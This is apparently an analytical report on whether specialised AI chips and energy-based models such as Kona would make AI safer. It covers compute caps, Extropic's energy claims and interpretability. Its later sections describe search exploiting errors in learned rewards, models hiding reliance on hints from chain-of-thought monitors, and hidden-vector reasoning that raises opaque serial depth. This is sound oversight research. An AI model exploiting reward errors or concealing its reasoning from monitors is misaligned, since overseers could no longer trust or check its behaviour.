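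The opposite policy lets compute grow but slows algorithmic progress. *AI 2040*, a plan that Forethought discusses, takes this approach and would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035. Forethought expects the policy to work less well than its supporters hope, because scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as runs get larger. Delaying a discovery can also make it more disruptive, since a method that cuts the compute needed threefold today might cut it a hundredfold at a much larger scale.

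Both conclusions support Bostrom's emphasis on hardware over software. But Forethought treats the evidence as moderate at best, because the measurements cover only pre-training. It also warns that if compute were fixed at a higher level, there might be many algorithms that nobody has had the means to find. A cap set at 10³² operations could therefore allow much faster progress than experience at smaller scales suggests.

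Cheaper chips make any cap on compute harder to enforce, because more groups can afford a run of any given size. AI Impacts notes that watching every run above 10²⁶ operations is much easier than watching every run above 10²⁰.

### Who gains when compute gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues describe the spread of AI with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the groups already ahead.

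Suppose a leading company can just afford to train a model with some dangerous ability. By the time a smaller company can afford the same model, the leader has moved on to something stronger. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before others catch up with the original ability the "critical period". Governments can use it to prepare defences. If budgets stay constant and everyone has the same chips and algorithms, its length is

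T = τ · log₂(leader's budget / follower's budget)

Here τ is how long the cost of a given performance takes to halve. The next table assumes that better algorithms halve the compute required every nine months, a rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition.

| Compute per dollar doubles every | Cost of a given performance halves every | Delay for a follower with a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
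| never | 9 months | 30 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 22 months |
| 1 year | 5.1 months | 17 months |

The middle row fits a real case. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. Doubling the rate of hardware progress would shorten the critical period in this example by about five months, but not eliminate it. Stopping hardware progress would not make the period last indefinitely, because algorithms would continue to improve.

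Leading developers could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in every field. Even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Some dangerous tools also already need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

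The access effect is especially serious if advanced models turn out to be uncontrollable. Responsible companies might stop building them, but each year more groups could afford to try, so a long pause would need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute. Slower hardware progress would give such a pause more time to work.

Many supporters of cheap compute see wider access as a benefit, because it could prevent a few companies or governments from controlling AI. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, takes this view. According to MEXC's summary, he claims that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it.

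Cheaper chips spread any given ability, but they don't necessarily reduce the leader's advantage, so they do more to widen access to older AI than to break up control of the newest. If avoidable loss follows a power law in compute, a company with ten times its rival's budget has a loss lower by the same percentage whether chips are cheap or expensive. With the transformer exponent of 0.093, that is about 19 per cent. The rival can catch up if extra performance stops being useful, and it can avoid the cost of training altogether by using publicly released or stolen weights. But in fields such as financial trading, where only the best system wins, even a small lead can be worth a great deal. Leaders have also increased their budgets faster than others and keep many of their discoveries secret.

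The worry about concentrated power also applies to restricting chips, since somebody has to decide who gets them. Unchained quotes Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objecting to safety plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He would instead speed up defensive and decentralised technology, an approach he calls d/acc. It is close to differential technological development and doesn't require chips in general to get cheaper.

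### The accelerationist case

Verdon's more basic reason for wanting better hardware is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement which holds that rapid technological progress is the best course for humanity. In 2022, as "Beff Jezos", he and the pseudonymous bayeslord wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text of the movement. The host of Moonshots (2024) described Verdon's mission as getting more intelligence out of each watt of power and making the universe as a whole more intelligent. Extropic's chips are his commercial attempt to do that.

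Guillaume Verdon bases his argument on thermodynamics in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Living things take in useful energy and give off heat, and he argues that arrangements of matter that do this well are exponentially more likely to arise. He infers that civilisation naturally tends to grow and that slowing down isn't really an option. He adds that people cooperate more when there is more to share, and that pessimism about the future helps bring about a bad one.

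*What are some good critiques of e/acc* gives the standard philosophical reply that something isn't good just because the universe tends towards it. It reports that supporters respond that fighting the universe is pointless. But thermodynamics doesn't determine how fast entropy must increase. It increases whether a log burns in an hour or rots over decades. People can therefore still choose how fast to develop chips and which kinds. The point about cooperation is more plausible, but it supports economic growth in general, and an economy can grow without the fastest possible progress in AI hardware.

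*The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) describes the accelerationist movement as mostly dead. Verdon still defends its ideas, however, and did so against Buterin in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

Bostrom acknowledged a better argument for speed, one that doesn't rely on thermodynamics. He reached his conclusion about hardware from an impersonal view, which counts people who might live in the future as well as those alive now. On a person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, faster progress looks better, because most of them will die within a century unless new technology saves them. *Superintelligence 27* adds that once existing people have a reasonable chance of living much longer, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe, so even on this view the case for taking risks to go faster weakens as medicine improves.

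## Whether a chip stays tied to the architecture it was built for

Bostrom's case against faster hardware is weakest for a chip that helps only a safer architecture, because such a chip would not speed up the development of more dangerous designs. This holds only until developers of those designs learn to use the chip too. They have a strong reason to try, since most of the money in AI is in transformers.

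### The graphics chip

The GPU is the best-known example of a chip used for more than its original purpose. Drawing a video-game scene means applying the same simple calculation to millions of points and pixels at once. Multiplying the large matrices in a neural network has the same structure, so researchers could run neural networks on GPUs even though nobody had designed GPUs for that. According to Extropic, researchers designed AI algorithms to run well on GPUs because GPUs were already popular, and GPUs were popular only because they were good at graphics.

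Chip designers then adapted their chips to the new customers. UC Santa Cruz (2024) reports that Nvidia now highly optimises its GPUs for matrix multiplication. They are less suited to networks that use ternary operations, which work with numbers that can take only three values. A team at the university took three weeks to build a hardware prototype that suits these networks better.

The GPU's original purpose was a poor guide to which programs it would favour, because it also sped up other programs that do the same arithmetic. Commercial demand then shaped later generations of GPUs. A chip built for random sampling suits the transformer less well than early GPUs did, because the transformer does very little random sampling and somebody has to rewrite it to use the chip.

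### A transformer-like model for a sampling chip

Extropic designed Z1, its first large sampling chip, before it considered running transformers on it. On 30 July 2026, Extropic (2026) described its chips as "purpose-built for probabilistic AI workloads". Five weeks later, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduced a family of "transformer-like" language models for Z1. The company's reason is commercial, as transformers account for an enormous share of the work done on AI chips and it sees a pressing need to reduce the energy they use.

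A neural network needs definite numbers, but a p-bit produces only a random +1 or −1. Extropic's solution is to average many samples. If a p-bit's neighbours and bias add up to z, it is +1 with probability σ(2z), so its average state is

2σ(2z) − 1 = tanh(z)

The function tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. A unit in a simple neural network also multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and squeezes the result, so the averaged output of one p-bit can replace the unit's output. Used this way, the chip does noisy arithmetic instead of drawing samples from a complicated distribution.

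If z is 0.55, the p-bit should be +1 about 75 per cent of the time, giving an average of 0.5. With 32 samples, the number Extropic assumes in its speed estimate, the average would typically be off by about 0.15. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many samples, but the user can choose the precision while the model is running.

Each input number is represented by four p-bits, which add or subtract 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 depending on their states. Since a p-bit on Z1 has 16 connections, an output can depend on only four input numbers, compared with all 512 in an ordinary transformer that uses lists of 512 numbers. Z1T therefore keeps less than 1 per cent of the ordinary transformer's connections between inputs and outputs.

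Z1T also changes attention. The weight on an earlier token depends on that token alone, not on how well it matches the current one, with an adjustment for the last few positions. The current token only controls how much of the weighted average passes through. The program can therefore keep running totals instead of comparing tokens in pairs, much as in linear attention. mlx-community's *Z1T-0 (MLX)*, a conversion of the released model for ordinary computers, describes it as "attention-free". Z1T is therefore weak evidence that sampling chips can run transformers, but it shows that a designer can depart somewhat from the transformer to suit the chip and still have a working language model.

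### How sparse models scale

Extropic also measured how much the missing connections hurt performance. It trained transformers in the style of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Each output took 4, 16, 32, 64 or 128 inputs, and attention reached back over the same number of tokens. It compared these with a fully connected version, using between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ operations.

Loss fell steadily as compute increased at every level of connectivity. But the fully connected models appeared to learn more per operation, and a sparse model had to be deeper and wider to match their parameter count. As a layer gets wider, a fixed number of connections becomes a smaller share of all possible connections. Z1 therefore saves energy overall only if its lower energy use per operation more than offsets the extra operations it needs.

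In separate runs, Extropic varied the size of Z1T, with four inputs per output and four-bit weights. Its claim that the design can match GPT-2 small is an extrapolation, and matching it would take about ten times more training compute. The runs also left out the rounding of intermediate values that the real chip would require.

### The hundredfold energy claim

Z1 would handle the sparse layers, while an FPGA, a digital chip with reconfigurable circuits, would do digital work such as calculating exponentials and keeping running totals. Extropic estimates that the system would use 0.29 microjoules per token, and compares this with the energy use of an Nvidia H100 GPU running at different fractions of its peak arithmetic speed.

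| Share of H100's peak speed | H100 energy per token | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.9 microjoules | 139× |
| 50% | 8.17 microjoules | 28× |
| 100% | 4.09 microjoules | 14× |

The headline claim of more than 100× comes from the first row. Extropic notes that models such as Llama 3 reach around 40 per cent, though very sparse models often do much worse.

Nobody has measured these savings on Z1. Extropic calculated the chip's energy use from its experience with similar p-bits on the earlier X0 chip, and the FPGA's from assumed energy use per operation. It left out the energy needed to move data between the two chips and did not work out how many Z1 chips the model would need. Extropic also calculated the H100's energy use, but it did measure the H100's speed, at 102 microseconds per token with optimised software, against an estimated 58.8 for Z1T. That test served one user with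 a tiny model and used 0.006 per cent of the GPU's peak speed. Extropic accepts that the H100 would be much more efficient if it processed many requests together.

The comparison also assumes the H100 multiplies by all the zeros in the sparse model. Some of the saving may therefore come from skipping zeros, which a digital chip could also do, rather than from using noise. It would be fairer to compare Z1T with the most efficient ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well.

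The largest omission is the final step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Running that step on the FPGA raises Z1T's energy use from 0.29 to about 136.4 microjoules per token. Extropic also excludes the step from the H100's figure, but including it in both figures would remove the saving. If the modelled version uses the same GPT-2 vocabulary of 50,257 tokens as the released model, the final step takes about 25.7 million multiplications, more than twice as many as the rest of the model. At 10 per cent of peak speed and Extropic's assumed energy per operation, the H100 would use about 91 microjoules on this step and 132 in total, slightly less than Z1T.

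The problem is worst in small models, where the final step is a much larger share of the work than in large ones. Extropic also suggests running that step on a more suitable digital chip.

Extropic's earlier image-generation claim also looks weaker under the post's assumption of 13 femtojoules per p-bit sample. The study by Jelinčič and colleagues assumed about 2 femtojoules per cell update. If the two figures cover the same work, the estimated energy saving on black-and-white images falls from 10,000-fold to about 1,500-fold.

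### The limit on partial offloading

If only part of a transformer's work moves to a sampling chip, the work left behind limits the total gain. The same rule about partial speed-ups limited Extropic's saving on colour photographs. The table shows the effect for chips that are 100 and 1,000 times more efficient at the work they take over.

| Share of energy moved to the new chip | Total saving with a chip 100 times more efficient | Total saving with a chip 1,000 times more efficient |
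|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 90% | 9.2× | 9.9× |
| 99% | 50× | 91× |

Suppose an H100 did Z1T's final scoring step, while Z1 and its FPGA did the rest. On the figures above, the part moved off the GPU accounts for about 31 per cent of the original energy, so even a 139-fold saving on that part would cut the total by a factor of only about 1.4.

The same limit applies inside Extropic's system. The FPGA uses about 97 per cent of the 0.29 microjoules, so p-bits that used no energy would raise the claimed saving only from 139× to 143×. Extropic reaches the same conclusion and thinks a chip designed for such models could reach 1,000× by taking over more of the FPGA's work.

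A chip can favour some architectures even when every architecture can use it. Suppose a chip is 100 times more energy-efficient at sampling than the hardware it replaces. A model that can move the work behind 99 per cent of its energy use to the chip cuts that use about 50-fold, while a transformer that can move only half cuts it about twofold. The first model's reduction is about 25 times larger, but this gap shrinks as developers find ways to move more of the transformer's work to the chip.

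Extropic's own estimates don't show a consistent advantage for sampling models. The roughly tenfold saving on colour photographs is smaller than any of the savings it claims for Z1T, though the baselines differ too much for an exact ranking.

### Extropic's long-term expectation

Extropic says its "long-term thesis" is still that its hardware will lead to a new breed of models native to it, as chips and algorithms develop together. It cites Hooker's essay on the hardware lottery. When it announced Z1, Extropic called for "a great algorithmic migration" to its kind of chip.

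The chip's sparse wiring has changed the model, and Extropic is using what it learned from Z1T to design later chips. If those chips suit transformer-like models better, money meant to support an alternative architecture will have improved hardware for the leading one.

Normal Computing has made a similar move. When it announced its CN101 chip, it planned to work towards supporting image and video diffusion models, and its chief executive spoke of "post-autoregressive architectures". It now concentrates on running language models. Two start-ups are a small sample, but both began with models that rely on randomness and then turned to the largest market.

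### Transformers on light and analogue memory

Optical chips use light to multiply numbers. In one design, a display encodes a list of numbers as brightness, a screen of adjustable transparency multiplies each number by a weight, and detectors add up the light that gets through. A GPU performs the same multiply-and-add operation, though the hardware is physically different.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Optical Transformers* that large transformers suit optical hardware especially well. Most of the energy goes into loading numbers and reading out results. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 3d² loads and readouts but d³ multiplications, or about 3/d loads and readouts per multiplication. That is 0.03 at a width of 100 and 0.0003 at a width of 10,000. Wide networks also need less light for each multiplication, because the random error depends on the total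 light reaching the detector.

Anderson and colleagues ran sample calculations from a real transformer on optical equipment. The equipment was too small and slow for the whole model, so they simulated the rest, leaving steps such as normalisation to a digital chip. They estimated that optical hardware would use about 140 times less energy than Nvidia's A100 GPU for a model with 530 billion parameters, and over 8,000 times less for a hypothetical model with about four quadrillion. They estimated no saving for small models. They also cite a tenfold improvement in the energy efficiency of digital chips every seven years. At that rate, if optical hardware took ten years to build and did not improve in that time, digital chips would be about 27 times more efficient and the 140-fold saving would shrink to about fivefold. But the team notes that more efficient memory and signal conversion would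 help optical chips too.

One argument is that GPUs and optical chips favour the same model designs. Both work best when a program does many calculations on each number it loads, so tuning a model for GPUs also makes it more efficient on optical chips. An unusual physical mechanism does not make a chip favour particular architectures if its main operation is still matrix multiplication.

Attention is harder for both optical and analogue hardware. *Lightening-Transformer* (2023) explains that earlier optical chips did well on convolutional networks, the standard image networks, because the weights stay fixed while the data change. Attention multiplies two sets of numbers that both change with every input. In response, the designers developed an optical chip for transformers, which removed an advantage convolutional networks had on earlier optical chips. Guo, Wang and Damry (2023), in *Inference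 Analysis of Optical Transformers*, estimated that optical hardware could run transformers 10 to 100 times as fast, but only when arithmetic rather than memory limits their speed.

Analogue memory chips address the memory limit by doing calculations in the same place the data are stored. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes a design that keeps a transformer's cache of earlier tokens inside the memory arrays and does the two main multiplications of attention there. Converting the intermediate results to digital form can cancel the savings in energy and chip area, so some researchers replace the exponential step in attention with a simpler one.

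There is still little evidence that these chips can handle whole language models. Na, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons*, found that hardware errors had little effect, but their study was numerical. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) tested a transformer of about 10.65 million parameters on analogue devices with only four settings each. The reported loss of 2.60, which corresponds to giving the correct next character a probability of about 7 per cent, was slightly better than that of rival analogue methods.

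*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) may matter more for selectivity because it presents a way to adapt existing language models to analogue chips without fully retraining them. If the method works at full scale, laboratories could move their transformers to the new hardware cheaply, whereas Z1T requires training a new model from scratch.

### What to look for once sampling chips are on sale

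Once customers have Z1, the most informative test would compare the energy the complete system uses with the best sampling-based model and with the best transformer-like model, on the same task and at equal quality. The chip's selectivity would be lasting if the sampling model still saved many times more energy after engineers had spent several years trying hard to adapt transformers to it. An early lead would be weak evidence of this, because Extropic has only begun to adapt them.

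Sales and chip designs would provide separate evidence. If customers used most sampling chips for sampling-based models, and later generations kept the sparse wiring and random updates because those customers needed them, the hardware would be supporting an alternative to the transformer. If most of the chips ran language models instead, and each generation added denser connections or more digital arithmetic for that work, demand would be causing the chips to be adapted to transformers.

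The chips might also run models like Z1T, which are neither ordinary transformers nor energy-based models that search for good answers. The hardware would then have changed the leading architecture, but not to the one its supporters wanted. Anyone promoting such a chip for safety reasons would have to assess the model people actually run on it.

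## Whether energy-based models would be safer than transformers

If sampling chips end up favouring energy-based models, that would make AI safer only if those models are safer than the transformers they replace. Yann LeCun makes the best-known argument that they would be. He has promoted energy-based models for many years and now chairs the technical research board of a company that sells one.

### LeCun's case for explicit objectives

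Developers make a language model behave well mostly by fine-tuning it on examples and feedback. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) argues that such a model only mimics the behaviour in its training data, and that developers cannot make it reliably factual or harmless without a major redesign. He wants AI whose safety comes from its design rather than from fine-tuning.

His alternative has a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. A task objective measures how far the system is from its goal, and guardrail objectives add a cost whenever it does something unsafe. The guardrails are immutable, so later training can't weaken them. To act, the system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

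cost = C_task(s_T) + Σ_t C_guard(s_t), where s_t = W(s_(t−1), a_t)

Here a_t is the action at step t, s_t is the predicted state of the world after that action, and W is the world model. The total cost works as an energy because good plans get low values. The guardrails apply at every step, so a plan that reaches the goal but does harm on the way gets a high value. LeCun points out that this is model predictive control, an established engineering method. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the remaining risk to that of aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

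The design has an advantage for oversight. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post, argues that the design would be much easier to interpret than most AI systems. An overseer who could read the world model's predictions could check a plan for catastrophic outcomes before the system carried it out. The design is also closer than a language model to the mathematically designed AI that Bostrom preferred, although its world model is still a trained network.

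However, a guardrail that is one term in a sum can be too weak. Suppose a delivery robot picks the route with the lowest total penalty. A short route through a crowd has a task penalty of 2 and a guardrail penalty of 5, while a long route around the crowd has a task penalty of 10 and no guardrail penalty. The totals are 7 and 10, so the robot goes through the crowd. Engineers can fix this by giving the guardrail more weight, or by rejecting every plan that breaks it.

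Deciding what a guardrail should measure is much harder. According to the forum post, LeCun doesn't specify this. A guardrail against injuring people has to detect them from the world model's internal numbers. If the robot's world model misses a child behind a trolley, the guardrail cost is zero and the plan looks safe. One commenter adds that these numbers may change as the world model learns, so a fixed rule could end up measuring something else.

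Commenters on the post also disagree about whether such a planner would be safe even with a good world model. Some regard any system that acts by minimising a cost as dangerous by default, because more power usually helps it reach a lower cost. Others expect such a system to be easier to supervise because it separates prediction from planning. Developers may lose that separation if they train all the parts together, since the world model could then learn to do some of the planning.

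### What Kona has demonstrated

The San Francisco start-up Logical Intelligence announced its energy-based model Kona 1.0 and LeCun's appointment together in January 2026. The model is meant for factories, power grids and chip design, where the company says behaviour must be "provably correct rather than statistically likely".

Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) describes how Kona produces a complete chain of reasoning at once, gives it an energy, and revises whichever parts keep the energy high. A language model usually has to rewrite everything after an early step to change that step. Kona can also score unfinished reasoning. The company says this lets it find the step that broke a constraint, whereas a single verdict at the end would show only that something had gone wrong. The system still uses language models to translate to and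 from ordinary language.

The public evidence for Kona is mainly a Sudoku demonstration. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports results from about a week of public use.

| | Kona | Leading language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles solved | 96.2% | 2% together; 6.9% for the best, GPT-5.2 |
| Time per puzzle | 0.313 seconds on average | up to 90 seconds |
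| Total cost | about $4 of GPU time | about $11,000 in fees |

Kona's figures are consistent with one another. Nearly 13,000 solved puzzles at 0.313 seconds each come to about 1.1 hours, and $4 is a plausible price for renting one GPU for that long. The cost comparison is less meaningful because it sets the bare cost of running Kona against the retail price of other companies' models, which The Generalist, a podcast that interviewed the company's founder, gives as an estimated $15,000. It also leaves out development costs for both.

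The company also switched off the language models' ability to run code, because the models could have written a short program to solve Sudoku by trial and error. That was reasonable for a test of unaided reasoning, but a customer with a real scheduling problem would let the model run code. The language models also had no special training in Sudoku, while Kona had learned it specifically, though not from solved puzzles, according to the company.

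No outside test of Kona seems to have been published, but other researchers have found that energy-based methods do very well at Sudoku. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.4 per cent on a standard set of very hard puzzles, with a model of only 1.8 million parameters. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (Whittington, 2026) reports 99.996 per cent on the same set, after training an energy function from the 1980s for 42 milliseconds on one GPU.

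But small networks without an energy function are also good at these puzzles. *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles* describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises a whole draft answer. It solved 87.4 per cent of the same set, while three language models solved none. Chen and colleagues list a score of 97.9 per cent for another model without an explicit energy. So most of the gap in the Kona demonstration probably comes from revising the whole grid and training for the task, not from the energy. The gap also depends on the kind of puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, a more varied set of visual puzzles, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6 per cent and the language model Grok 4 scored 66.7. Whittington concludes that Sudoku is too easy to show which reasoning methods will scale.

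### Scoring an answer and proving it correct

On its product page, *Kona 1.0*, Logical Intelligence promises "Certainty, Not Probability" and claims that the model enforces constraints and replaces trust with proof. The Sudoku results don't support this, because Kona failed on about one puzzle in 26 even though the rules are simple and exact. A low energy is the network's estimate that an answer satisfies the constraints, and that estimate can be wrong.

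Anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid with a few lines of code, whichever model filled it in. Whole-answer scoring helps Kona find and repair its mistakes, but it doesn't make the answer easier for an outsider to check.

The company's more impressive results come from Aleph, a system that coordinates Kona, language models and other tools. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university-level mathematics problems. It also claimed a perfect score on Verina, a test of verified programming, and said the benchmark's authors had confirmed it. In these tests, a separate program checks every step of a proof. This gives real assurance, but it would work the same way on a proof written by a transformer. The scores are also for the whole system, so they don't show what Kona contributed.

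TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of an interview with a company executive, emphasises that energy-based models give the same answer every time. Repeatable answers make testing easier, but they can still be wrong. An operator can also make a language model nearly repeatable by always taking its most likely token.

### How search finds the errors in a learned energy

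Sudoku has exact rules, but nobody can write down an exact rule for a harmless medical plan or an honest report. For such tasks, a network has to learn the energy from examples. It will then give some bad answers too low an energy, and a search for the lowest energy tends to find them.

Suppose one candidate in a million is a bad answer to which the network mistakenly gives a very low energy. If the program draws ten candidates at random and keeps the one with the lowest energy, it has about a 0.001 per cent chance of picking such an answer. With a million candidates, the chance is about 63 per cent. Gradient descent can find such an answer much sooner than random draws.

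Cheaper hardware makes this problem worse. A chip that cut the cost of each candidate a thousandfold would let users search a thousand times as many for the same money. The larger search would find better answers where the energy function is accurate, but it would also find more candidates that score well only because of errors in that function.

Developers of language models already have this problem. They often train a reward model, a network that scores answers as a human judge would, and then train the language model to score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a language model trained on the reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A reward is an energy with the sign reversed, so an energy-based model that searches hard for low-energy answers has the same weakness.

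### Why a reward-trained transformer is also energy-based

The usual protection is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Training then aims to maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives this answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the original model's probability. The reward is r(x,y), and β sets how strongly the training objective penalises the trained model for differing from the original. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

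The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that condition. At the best possible π, a small change in any answer's probability makes no difference to the total, which gives

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y|x) produces three factors: π_ref(y|x), exp(r(x,y)/β) and exp(−(λ + β)/β). The last is the same for every answer, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. Calling it 1/Z(x) gives

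π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

This is an energy-based distribution. Setting E(x,y) = −log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β gives π(y|x) = exp(−E(x,y))/Z(x), the standard formula for turning energies into probabilities. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the result this way and notes that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reaches the same distribution by treating the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

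The formula also shows how the penalty limits exploitation. Suppose ordinary answers all have a reward of 0, and the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer that the reward model wrongly scores 10.

| Price of drifting, β | How often the best policy gives the answer that fools the reward model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the original model could give. A program that only looks for the lowest learned energy is at that extreme. An energy-based model that samples in proportion to probability, or includes a term for how ordinary an answer is, has some of the same protection as the transformer.

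Real training only approximates the ideal distribution, and the trained transformer still writes one token at a time. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) describes the reinforcement-learning step as distilling the energy-based optimum into a network that needs only one sample to answer. So the practical difference is that reward training searches in advance and stores the result in the weights, while Kona searches after it receives the question.

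Searching at the time of use has some safety benefits, since an operator can see the score and add a constraint without retraining. But a transformer can have these benefits too if the operator pairs it with a scoring model. *Energy Based Models* (Shekhar, 2026) describes an energy-based scorer with 55 million parameters that picks the best of several solutions written by Llama 3 8B. It raised Llama's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems to 90.7 per cent. Such a system uses both families of model, so comparing their safety makes little sense.

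### Reasoning without readable text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it, or have another model read it, to look for signs of cheating or harmful intentions. Kona reasons in continuous vectors, lists of numbers with no fixed meaning in words, so overseers don't have this useful source of evidence. Logical Intelligence says on its website that its models plan and "self-align" without explicit text, and presents this as a strength.

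The text was never a complete record, because models often rely on a hint without mentioning it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, used this behaviour to measure how much harder oversight becomes without the text. They trained several versions of a one-billion-parameter language model, some reasoning in text and others in hidden vectors, to use hints such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020. A model counted as relying on a hint if adding it changed the model's answer to match. The monitors had to detect this without seeing how the model answered when it had no hint.

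Readable reasoning helped monitors on mathematics problems, because the steps often didn't lead to the answer the model gave. It helped less on everyday questions, since many arguments can support the same answer. The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers as it produced the answer. It worked on both kinds of model without using the reasoning text. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the network mattered more than whether the reasoning was in text. Their models were small and had learned a single, known kind of misbehaviour. A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, while a person reading text may notice something unexpected.

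*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes a larger comparison, between a text diffusion model and Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it was adapted from. The diffusion model passes vectors as well as words from one revision of the text to the next. The paper measures opaque serial depth, the longest chain of calculations a model can do without passing through a state people can read.

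| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The vectors were mostly readable. The model did just as well on tests of ability when the team reduced each vector to its eight most likely tokens. Many of these tokens were guesses at the final text or at nearby words. Monitors could also get about as much information from DiffusionGemma's outputs as from Gemma 4's. It was harder to work out how the model reached its answers, because any word can change at any step and later words can influence earlier ones.

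This is encouraging for models that revise whole answers, but Engels and colleagues warn against generalising from it. DiffusionGemma's design pushes its vectors towards the numbers that stand for words. A model trained differently, or trained heavily on results alone, might develop vectors that nobody can translate into words. Each step of gradient descent runs the network forwards and backwards, so a hundred steps in unreadable vectors would give an energy-based model roughly 200 times the opaque depth of a single run.

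### How much interpretability research carries over

Most interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal numbers mean, has studied transformers. How much of it applies to energy-based models depends on the kind of model. If the energy function is itself a transformer, as in Gladstone and colleagues' Energy-Based Transformer, researchers can use probes and alter its internal numbers to see what changes. The logit lens, which translates internal numbers into likely words, has no obvious equivalent in a network that outputs only an energy. It worked on DiffusionGemma because that model still predicts words.

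Researchers disagree about how far they can read hidden reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) studied language models of up to eight billion parameters that reason in vectors. It reports that probes found meaningful steps, and that adjusting the vectors along the directions the probes identified improved the models' reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), however, argues that a pattern in the vectors counts as an explanation only if controlled interventions show that it affects the answer, and that a misleading interpretation could lead people to monitor the wrong features.

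Some energy-based models are much easier to understand than any large transformer. Whittington reports that the weights of his Sudoku model are interpretable and contain the puzzle's constraints. The couplings of a Boltzmann machine without hidden bits are also easy to interpret. These models are easy to understand because they are simple, and adding hidden bits or a deep network makes them more powerful but harder to understand. So they don't show that an energy-based model as capable as a modern language model would be easy to understand.

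Sampling chips could also make monitoring harder in practice. They save energy partly by moving little data, and a monitor that needed the intermediate states would have to move them off the chip.

### What a safety comparison would have to measure

Nobody seems to have published a safety comparison between an energy-based model and a transformer with similar abilities. The DeepMind study is the closest, but DiffusionGemma is a transformer that generates text by diffusion and doesn't search for low-energy answers. A useful comparison would have to cover at least legibility, checkable constraints and calibrated uncertainty (when a model is 90 per cent confident, it is right 90 per cent of the time).

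| Property | Possible test | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Plant a known misbehaviour in both models and see how often monitors detect it | Transformers that reason in vectors aren't always harder to monitor |
| Checkable constraints | Count violations on unfamiliar problems, using a checker that neither model trained against | Energy-based models do very well on Sudoku, where the rules are exact |
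| Calibrated uncertainty | Compare stated confidence with actual accuracy | Low energy often accompanies correct puzzle answers |

Energy-based models may be better at showing when their answers are uncertain. Chen and colleagues found that their model's correct Sudoku answers settled at low energies, while wrong ones kept changing. Choosing the lowest-energy answer out of five cut the error rate from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent. But on hard mazes, it cut the error rate only from 12.6 to 11.7 per cent. Either all five attempts usually failed together, or the correct answer often didn't have the lowest energy.

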